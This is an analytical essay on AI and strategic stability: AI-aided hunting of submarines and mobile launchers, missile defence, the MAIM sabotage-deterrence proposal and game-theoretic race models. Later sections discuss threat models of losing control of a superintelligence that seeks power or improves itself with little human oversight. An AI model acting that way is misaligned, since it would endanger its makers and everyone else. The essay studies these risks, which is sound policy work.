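Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. The sea is noisy and getting noisier as commercial shipping grows, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with other submarines underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor and picking out patterns that human analysts would miss, and underwater drones might add more sensors. The US Navy has sponsored work on using machine learning to outperform people at tracking. John Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode confidence in assured retaliation.

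Better analysis helps only if the sensors pick up a signal. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the oceans will not become transparent soon, because underwater drones are too limited in size and power and communicating underwater is too difficult. Watching even British and Chinese submarines, which have to leave port through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. States can also use decoys and interfere with sensors, and Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own forces protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next twenty years.

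An attacker also needs to find every submarine. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of knowing where each one is, the chance of knowing where all eight are is only 43 percent. A single missile submarine can carry more than a hundred warheads, so missing one would make the attack a disaster. The 43 percent figure again holds only if the chances are independent, but a new detection method that worked on one submarine of a class might work on all of them. Such a method is the most plausible way AI could surprise the sceptics.

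### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, look more vulnerable. Russia and China rely on them, and the United States has none. They move on land, where satellites can see them, and their owners have displayed them in parades, so there are plenty of images for training software to recognise them. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. AI is good at sorting through such data.

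Horowitz points out that after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the information has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to reach the target, by which time the launcher may have moved. The area in which it could be grows with roughly the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts that area to about a quarter. AI could help considerably by speeding up the analysis, but the weapon would still take time to arrive. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but Russia and China are much larger than Iraq.

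The owners' countermeasures can be simple. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, decoy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. Nets and decoys don't require advanced AI. If half of the apparent launchers are decoys and the attacker can't tell which, it has to track and strike twice as many targets. AI may learn to recognise decoys, though it can also help the owners design better ones. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset gains in surveillance, and that some of the searching may be computationally intractable even for very advanced systems. Winter-Levy takes a somewhat weaker position.

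Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but argues that the leader in AI would adapt to each countermeasure faster than the defender could introduce new ones. This is plausible for software, which the leader could update within days, but less convincing for tunnels, because recognising that a launcher has entered one does not reveal which exit it will use.

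### Command systems

A state with plenty of surviving missiles cannot retaliate if nobody can order their launch. The American command system has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls the command system's modernisation long overdue. It notes that the United States is moving from analogue equipment to digital networks while Russia develops more threatening anti-satellite weapons.

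Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. AI is already changing cyber operations quickly, and the networks involved are secret. A flaw in common software could also affect many parts of a command system at once, which would be a clear case of correlated failure.

But the attacker would have to rely on an operation it could never rehearse on the real network. Hiding in a rival's nuclear command system for months would also be dangerous, because the rival might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and they can keep some equipment off digital networks.

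Several states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Dead Hand system served the same purpose. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. AI makes little difference there because the difficulty is reaching the bunkers rather than finding them. An attacker who disrupts communications is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. States can also lower c fairly cheaply, since a letter in a safe costs almost nothing compared with a submarine.

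### Missile defence

Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the rest feasible, because even a very successful strike would miss some weapons. He also thinks cheaper manufacturing could allow thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based ones within a superpower's normal defence budget. If five missiles survived a strike and defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have about a 95 percent chance of stopping all five.

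Lalwani and Winter-Levy think attackers will keep their advantage. A defence has less than half an hour to detect the missiles, predict their paths and hit objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, while telling warheads from decoys. AI might help with most of these tasks. But software that recognises decoys needs examples to learn from, and a rival can hide its decoys or spoil the data by behaving misleadingly during missile tests. The rival can also turn to other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that missile interceptors could not stop.

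This disagreement depends mainly on cost. Suppose that stopping one more warhead costs ten times as much as adding one. If AI makes everything ten times cheaper for both sides, the ratio does not change and the defence still cannot keep up. If only the leader's costs fall tenfold, the two sides pay the same, and the richer one can win. The case against mutual vulnerability therefore depends much more on the gap between the rivals than on how advanced AI becomes. Glaser's old argument, that a modest investment in retaliation can offset a large investment in defeating it, would hold in the first case and fail in the second.

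### How long would the lead have to last?

Pimpale estimates America's AI lead over China at about seven months, much shorter than the two to five years he thinks a breakout would take. He expects the gap to grow, because a state with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster and because governments will guard secrets that researchers now carry from one company to another. Both are possible, but a rival seven months behind would reach the leader's present level of AI long before the leader had finished building its new systems.

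The online forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives its owner time to invest in more resilient forces, and that a state without comparable AI could not do so fast enough. Winter-Levy accepts this logic. In his account, the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when a second-strike force is vulnerable.

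How visible the advantage is may matter as much as how quickly it arrives. Other states would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit or millions of sensors in the sea, and would probably have years to respond. They might not notice a breakthrough in analysing data that the United States already collects. Keeping a lead secret gives a rival no warning that it needs to respond, but a government can't use a capability to coerce or bargain with a rival that doesn't know about it.

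Even a government with a real advantage would have to trust it enough to strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the system's developers calculate a 99.9 percent chance of success, but there is a 5 percent chance that they have made a basic mistake and the true chance is only 50 percent. The overall chance is then about 97.4 percent, still below the 99 percent that the cautious leader in the earlier example required. Better AI could easily raise the developers' 99.9 percent, but only realistic testing would do much to reduce the 5 percent chance of a basic mistake, and nobody can rehearse a strike on a rival's entire arsenal.

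Some strategists would settle for much less than complete success. Winter-Levy notes that many academics consider destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal pointless because the rest would still be devastating, whereas the United States has long been interested in damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Which view is right can depend on the size of the arsenal. Destroying 95 percent of China's 620 warheads would leave 31, some of which could not reach the United States, while destroying the same share of Russia's stockpile would leave more than 200. AI may therefore make damage limitation look worthwhile against China well before it does against Russia.

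### Doubts about survival and the adoption of AI

States also have to decide how much AI to use in their own nuclear forces. Horowitz argues that their choice will depend on how confident they are that those forces would survive. A state that trusts its second-strike force has little reason to use unreliable software to gain a few minutes, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack may accept the risk. It might automate its warning systems, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or let a machine trigger retaliation.

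Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. The American air force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber partly because the plane would carry nuclear weapons, whereas Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers as well as Poseidon. Russia is an awkward example because it has the world's largest arsenal and should feel secure. Horowitz attributes its interest to weakness in conventional forces, which may make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they do not trust their own soldiers to obey. With so few cases, it is hard to tell these explanations apart, and Horowitz says that evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is only beginning to appear.

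AI could give leaders more time to think by recognizing a missile launch faster, and software does not get tired. AI becomes dangerous when people trust it too much. There are no data from real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulations, and it might fail in a situation they had not imagined. Petrov questioned an alarm in 1983, but an officer who had learned to rely on such a system might not.

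Horowitz thinks this risk is greatest early on. People often expect more of a new technology than it can deliver, and then defer to machines that make mistakes. After some failures they may trust the technology too little, even though it has improved, until experience corrects their expectations. On this account, the worst case is software that is impressive enough to adopt but not yet safe. Very slow progress in AI would leave militaries unwilling to use the software, and very fast progress might make it reliable before they came to depend on it.

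### Fear of being disarmed

If Chinese leaders believe that American AI can find their submarines and launchers, they will respond to that belief whether or not it is true. The United States would find it hard to reassure them, because China can count interceptors and silos from space, but no inspection could easily show that an algorithm does not exist or does not work.

Many of the natural responses preserve the ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions launchers that drive faster, submarines that communicate less often, and local commanders with authority to launch. A state could also adopt launch on warning, as Cunningham and Fravel feared China might. Each of these raises s or lowers c in the survival calculation, but could also worsen the consequences of a crash, a lost message or a false alarm. Advanced AI might then leave states still deterred from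 deliberate attack, but make non-use less secure to the extent that it has depended on luck.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A government that wrongly believes its AI has found every enemy weapon may take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. Horowitz warns about such overconfidence in AI surveillance. The enemy might then feel pressure to fire before losing its weapons, even though neither side could actually disarm the other. Ellsberg's "critical risk", the point at which striking first looks better than waiting, depends on such beliefs.

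These fears could become acute before anyone builds the systems that Pimpale describes. A leader who expects a rival to be able to disarm the country in three years has a reason to act while the country can still retaliate, even if the forecast is wrong. The leader could go to war or, less drastically, sabotage the AI project expected to give the rival its advantage.

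## The proposal that rivals can deter each other by threatening AI projects

In March 2025 three prominent Americans in AI proposed turning this temptation into a form of deterrence: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), they called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

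Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. They think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it might invent weapons nobody else could resist, and could overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the AI itself would endanger everyone. A government would therefore try to disable the project while it still could.

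A rival could respond in several ways. The mildest are spying and covert interference with the training of a new model. Open cyberattacks are more serious. The last resort is a physical attack on data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers where companies train and run AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave this way anyway. They write that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement from ending in war, they advise governments to make clear which steps would bring which responses and which AI projects they regard as harmless. They also advise them to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to allow some inspection. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals, but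 Mazarr calls MAIM its linchpin in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research institute.

States have often sabotaged one another's weapons programmes, which gives the forecast some support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI policies, suggests that a regime in which states threaten sabotage may be the default, but describes its likelihood and stability as uncertain.

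### Prevention instead of punishment

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack that it could not stop or even see coming, because it could retaliate afterwards. MAIM works only if a state can find a rival's project and stop it before it succeeds, because a government that already had a superintelligence might be able to block any response. Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War stalemate, in which neither side could launch a successful first strike.

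The threat also has to be far more reliable. Say that winning the race is worth V to a government, that a sabotaged attempt costs it C, and that its rival has a probability q of stopping the attempt in time. On average, the attempt is a bad bet only if:

q > V / (V + C)

This is the same inequality as for nuclear retaliation, where an attacker who stood to gain 1 and lose 100 would hold back if the chance of retaliation was above about 1 percent. Under MAIM the prize is large and the penalty is small, so a threat of sabotage has to be close to certain to deter. If a state would gain 100 by winning and lose 10 if its project were wrecked, its rival must be able to stop the attempt about 91 percent of the time.

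The figures are invented, and the prize may be worth much less, since a superintelligence would be worth nothing to makers who could not control it. A rival can also raise C by threatening something worse than sabotage, but then most of the deterrence would come from the threat of war.

### How much a setback hurts

Restraint under mutual vulnerability depends on five conditions, the first of which is that the leader making the decision must find the harm unacceptable. A leader may accept the loss of a data centre, unlike the loss of a city. An online forum essay, *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, argues that sabotage only delays or degrades an AI project, so the loss is too small to deter. A government can repair the damage and try again. If its rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is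 67 percent.

Iran's nuclear programme, for example, suffered such a delay. Malicious software discovered in 2010, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and carried on.

However, delay is worth more in a close race. If the United States leads China by seven months, as Pimpale estimates, sabotage that delayed American developers by a year would put China five months ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects, and if it did, both countries would advance more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that such deterrence slows a state's own AI development along with its rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably welcome that. But if the slowdown came from repeated sabotage, deterrence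 would have failed, and two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's most valuable industry indefinitely.

### Data centres in the place of cities

The second condition is that a state can still inflict the harm after its rival's first move. In an AI race, an obvious first move is to protect the project by hardening data centres, hiding them or spreading the work among many sites. Nuclear strategists generally welcomed such protection for missiles because it made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, protecting AI projects is destabilising because a state with a well-protected project can race without fear of sabotage.

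Data centres therefore take the place of Cold War cities as the valuable things that each side has to leave exposed. The superpowers accepted some exposure when they agreed by treaty in 1972 to limit missile defences, but those defences did not work well anyway. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller attributes nuclear vulnerability far more to the physics of missile defence than to any American wish to be vulnerable. Physics does not keep data centres exposed in the same way. Mueller adds that deliberately leaving American AI vulnerable would be hard physically, because it is so large and has so many duplicate parts, and politically, because private companies own most of it.

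Those companies also have ordinary reasons to protect their work. Protecting models from theft makes them harder for a foreign government to tamper with, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want dangerous AI kept out of terrorists' hands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

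Even that threat may be empty. In a 2025 commentary, Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit them all. If only a few very large sites can train the leading models, disabling those could be enough, and their electricity use makes them hard to hide. Disabling a few sites would not be enough if developers learned to spread the work across many smaller ones, and Mazarr expects computing power to come increasingly from linked systems.

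Some of MAIM's critics at RAND recommend the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking it, and to promise formally not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem resilient, and draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. These proposals are much closer to the logic of a second-strike force than MAIM is. However, they do little to reassure a government that is losing the race, because the leading country can continue its work under better protection. Mazarr relies on restraint, and on neither side falling far behind, to address that fear.

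### Seeing the project and knowing the threat

Both sides also have to know that the harm would follow. For MAIM, a state must be able to watch its rival's progress, and the rival must believe that the state is watching and could act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's inventors acknowledge.

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to observe. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a few companies make most of the advanced chips and that large data centres are easy to spot. But counting chips does not show who controls them or what they are used for, and better algorithms can get more capability from the same machines.

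False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is about to build a dangerous system, and that an intelligence service detects 90 percent of such cases but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when nothing is wrong. An alarm would then be correct only about 32 percent of the time, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

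The range of responses is a partial answer, because a government with weak evidence can choose a mild one, which does less harm if the evidence is wrong. But mild responses are also less likely to stop a project. Secret ones may not deter anyone, because engineers may blame their own software if a training run fails for no apparent reason. A government also cannot easily prove that it has secret access to a rival's systems, because the rival would then learn what to repair, whereas displaying a missile takes away much less of its value.

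Public warnings can also backfire. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting American AI, cautions that officially naming AI assets as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability. The same could happen if governments published the list of steps and responses that MAIM calls for.

The leaders concerned must also take superintelligence seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), defending MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that national security officials will understand the stakes. Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right about the future, but Mazarr sees no sign that either government is thinking this way yet. Data centres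 may be open to sabotage today, but a threat does not deter if nobody has made or noticed it, so it is hard to accept that MAIM already exists.

### Where to draw the line

Both sides must also be able to recognise the forbidden act and tell who committed it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) lists a clear red line among the features that make nuclear deterrence work, along with visibility, attribution, forces that survive an attack and near-certain retaliation. A dangerous advance in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, because a new model is usually somewhat better than the last one and nobody can say in advance which improvement will be the dangerous one.

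In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, argues that deterrence needs a line that the other side has been told about and a credible threat to enforce it. He argues that MAIM as proposed does not meet these conditions, and looks for a level of AI progress that other states could monitor and that would leave them time to interrupt a project. As a precedent, he mentions MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium, under which the line would at least be part of an agreement and members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

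Mazarr doubts that a suitable level exists. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and to arrive much earlier in some fields than in others.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line based on what developers do rather than on how capable their models are. They would forbid an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems have wide freedom to design their successors with very little human oversight. They consider this the most likely route to dominance and think it would alarm a state's allies as well as its enemies, because the result might be uncontrollable.

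This is the best red line anyone has proposed, but it is still unclear. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A company could gradually hand over the rest of the work while a few employees remained nominally in charge. A foreign intelligence service would find it much easier to judge the size of the building than the quality of those employees' supervision.

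Mueller observes that an explicit red line lets an opponent come right up to it safely, whereas a less precise threat might keep the opponent further away. Nuclear powers have often been vague about what would make them retaliate. They could still deter opponents because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation was frightening, whereas sabotage is a much milder threat.

The state running a large AI project is usually easy to identify, but the state that sabotaged it may not be. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. A state might therefore be tempted by covert sabotage even if the sabotage had little effect on whether its rival kept racing.

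### When AI speeds up its own development

The fifth condition is that neither side is about to escape mutual vulnerability. MAIM was proposed because one side might escape, since a superintelligence could put its owner beyond the reach of any rival. Rivals can prevent this through sabotage only if they have time to carry it out.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that such self-improvement might advance AI faster than society can understand it and respond. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations.

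Suppose a government needs three months to notice a change in its rival's research, check the evidence and agree on a response. If the rival's AI has made its research ten times faster, the rival will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in two and a half years. Brundage points out that the Cold War powers had a long time to develop ideas about deterrence and build contacts between their armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

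This makes the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose difficult to enforce. An intelligence recursion would be the clearest warning sign, but once it was under way there might be little time to respond. A government would have to act on signs that one was about to begin, when the evidence would be weaker and the rival's activity would look more like ordinary engineering. It could also prepare an automatic response, but would then risk attacking over a false alarm. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They added that a state able to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it could in effect veto its rival's sabotage.

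An explosion may not happen, and Ord allows that self-improvement might produce growth that is important but much smaller. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a brilliant weapon design still requires factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. If progress is gradual and uneven, governments will have time to respond to one another but less reason to attack, because no single project will seem about to give a rival complete dominance.

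MAIM is therefore most plausible if AI advances quickly enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to step in, and nobody knows whether it will. Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improving AI includes monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. These restrictions would give governments more time to react, but a state that accepted them would already be cooperating.

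### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

Even a government that could detect a rival's AI project, recognise the danger and act in time might not dare to. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear installations in 1969 but did not, although China had very little to retaliate with. The United States and China each have far more now than China had then. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

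Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for a preventive attack in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest (2026) place this work and *Superintelligence Strategy* at opposite extremes of the debate about how likely preventive conflict is in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

The first of two replies is that governments have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, when the alternative seemed bad enough. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. However, Kennedy ordered a blockade and made a deal instead of attacking the missiles, so the crisis is better evidence that leaders will risk war than that they will start one.

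The other reply is that an attack need not be large. India struck Pakistani airbases in May 2025, and a few weeks later Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their bases. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. Those attacks took place during open fighting, but they suggest that a state could damage an isolated data centre without starting a nuclear war. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure beforehand which ones.

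He also points out that retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind. Such a state might gladly trade some of its own data centres for the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. This makes limited sabotage by the weaker side fairly credible. The stability-instability paradox may apply here too. This is a difficulty for MAIM because a determined government could recover from small attacks, while an attack large enough to end its programme would be much more likely to lead to war.

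Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than as an attempt to prevent one, though they do not expect war in either case. A state that already had such a system would have a clearer idea of what it was worth, and perhaps better means of attacking others. This finding fits MAIM badly, because Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise rivals restraining a state that is racing ahead. If the leader can sabotage its rivals much more easily than they can sabotage it, the threat is no longer mutual.

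### What kind of deterrence is this?

MAIM differs from the kind of mutual vulnerability that explains nuclear restraint. Two states with second-strike forces gain nothing by acting first, so neither has to hurry. Under MAIM, a state that fears its rival's AI project has to act first, and sabotage may become harder each month it waits.

The scheme ranges from preventive sabotage, which states already practise against other kinds of weapons programme, to a threat of preventive war. A familiar cause of such attacks is that a state growing stronger cannot easily convince rivals that it will behave well later. Patell and Guest divide this problem in two. Penalties large enough to make a government keep its word today may seem trivial once AI has made it far more powerful. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders may take office or current ones may change their minds. Hendrycks and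 Khoja conclude that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them.

Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that credible promises would be very hard to make if everyone were certain that the United States was about to become dominant. But rivals would probably be unsure whether AI could make a state dominant, whether the United States would achieve that dominance, and whether it would then want to destroy them. Partial reassurance might then be enough to persuade them that an attack isn't worth the risk.

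Nuclear deterrence matters here because both states would fear that a fight over data centres could become a nuclear war. That fear would restrain the saboteur as well as the state racing to develop AI. The outcome of a dispute over an AI project would then depend on which side was willing to run more risk, as in any other crisis between nuclear powers. Each side could also claim to be defending the status quo, one by saying that it was only building computers on its own territory and the other by saying that it was preserving the balance of power.

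Powell's formula for resolve gives an idea of who would prevail. Suppose either side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A state that expects to lose 50 if its rival's project succeeds, and would gain nothing new by stopping it, has a resolve of 50 percent. A rival that would gain 50 by finishing the project, and would lose nothing by abandoning it, has a resolve of about 33 percent and should give way. But if the first state thinks there is only an even chance that the project would harm it, its expected loss is 25 and its resolve falls to 25 percent, so the rival should carry on.

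The scheme therefore depends heavily on how much governments fear a rival's superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the argument for MAIM, Delaney asks whether China would even keep track of American progress. China would also have to conclude that this progress threatened its survival, and existing nuclear arsenals make that less likely. Fearon argues that even massive economic growth from advanced AI would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. If he is right, a country with a secure second-strike force would not have to fear conquest by a rival with superintelligence, and would have little reason to risk a war to stop the rival from building it.

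The military case for MAIM is thus strongest for a government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate. A second-strike force offers no obvious protection against an AI that nobody controls, but the state running the project also has reason to fear such an AI and might hold back without any threat from abroad.

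## Models of a race in which both sides could suffer an AI catastrophe

The danger of losing control of an AI might restrain the country building it, whatever its rivals did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain a superintelligence, even if it acts in ways they did not intend. Its makers might specify the wrong goals, or it might learn different goals from the ones they intended. It might also seek power, which is useful for almost any goal. Such a system would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. If American and Chinese leaders believed this, each government might hold back out of self-interest, much as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear rivals.

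Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks this race is worth winning should also fear it. Advocates of racing assume that the first superintelligence could overpower any country's armed forces, which would include those of the country that built it. A superintelligence would give its builder a decisive lead only if it improved very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and quick improvement would leave little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument is strongest against people who expect total victory and weaker against a government that wants only a modest advantage.

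A danger to both countries does not necessarily restrain either of them. Game theorists who have modelled the race reach opposite conclusions about whether it does, mostly because they assume different things about what the rival will do.

### Why a larger disaster might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In his nuclear case, a first strike costs I to carry out. With probability p it disarms the rival and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the rival retaliates and does damage D. A state that waits gains and loses nothing. Solving the basic inequality for a first strike for the size of the prize shows that V must exceed:

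V* = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when p is 50 percent, and more than 910 when p is 10 percent. If D doubles, these figures rise to 202 and 1,810. Deterrence is therefore stronger when the damage is greater or the second-strike force is harder to destroy.

In Tan's AI race, p is the chance that the first advanced AI anyone deploys stays under control. If it does, the country that deployed it takes the whole prize. If it does not, both countries lose D. The leader can therefore expect p × V − (1 − p) × D − I. The follower gets none of the prize but faces the same disaster, so it can expect −(1 − p) × D. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both and cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever:

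V > I / p

With I at 1 and p at 50 percent, a country deploys the AI if the prize is worth more than 2, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or 10,000. If that loss would be 100, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is worth at least 102. Between 2 and 102, the country deploys the AI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for policymakers, he concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters and is "merely a baseline condition".

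### When the loss cancels

Tan's result depends on assuming that the two countries are identical and risk-neutral, that the first to deploy takes nearly everything, and that a disaster is equally likely and equally costly whichever country causes it. The most important assumption is that a country cannot prevent deployment by waiting, because its rival will deploy instead. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, not as a choice that might be deterred.

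This last assumption explains most of the contrast with nuclear weapons. In the nuclear formula, waiting is safe because the rival waits too. If the same were true of AI, waiting would again have a payoff of zero, the expected loss would no longer cancel out, and the prize would again have to be worth 102. If a nuclear rival were certain to attack, waiting would mean losing D. As Ellsberg worried in 1960, greater damage would then make a first strike more attractive if it had some chance of disarming the rival.

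Tan has some reason to treat the nuclear and AI cases differently. A state with a secure second-strike force can expect its rival not to attack, because an attack would be suicidal. A country that delays its AI has no comparable way to make its rival delay. But the rival might still hold back because it fears an accident of its own.

The model also leaves out the option of both countries waiting, because it compares leading with following at a single moment. Tan assumes that the chance of keeping AI under control rises with time spent on safety research, t, according to the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ were 0.1 a year, the chance would be about 50 percent after seven years and 90 percent after 23, so both countries could gain a great deal by waiting.

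As evidence, Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning about catastrophe. His model predicts this, but it would also have happened if the leaders had not believed the warnings.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier decision, in which each country chooses between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one chooses the careful pace, its chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either country chooses the faster pace, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

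Going faster alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither country would gain by abandoning it alone, if:

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing and x is 20 percent, the expected loss must exceed 30 for restraint to be stable. Below that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Above it, racing is also stable, because a careful country still faces the expected loss if its rival races. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

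An example with illustrative figures shows how this fits with Tan's result. If both countries hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Any race also lowers each country's expected payoff by 100 × r, where r is the risk of catastrophe. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Risk of catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
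|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| 5% | Race | 5 | −5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −20 |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 20 percent, each side does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. The threshold is 10 percent, where the expected loss from catastrophe equals the advantage of being the only side to race.

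The last column reproduces Tan's result. When the rival races, the country faces the same expected loss whether or not it races too, so only the 10 points of advantage affect its choice. When the rival holds back, there is no risk of catastrophe unless the country races, so the full expected loss counts against racing.

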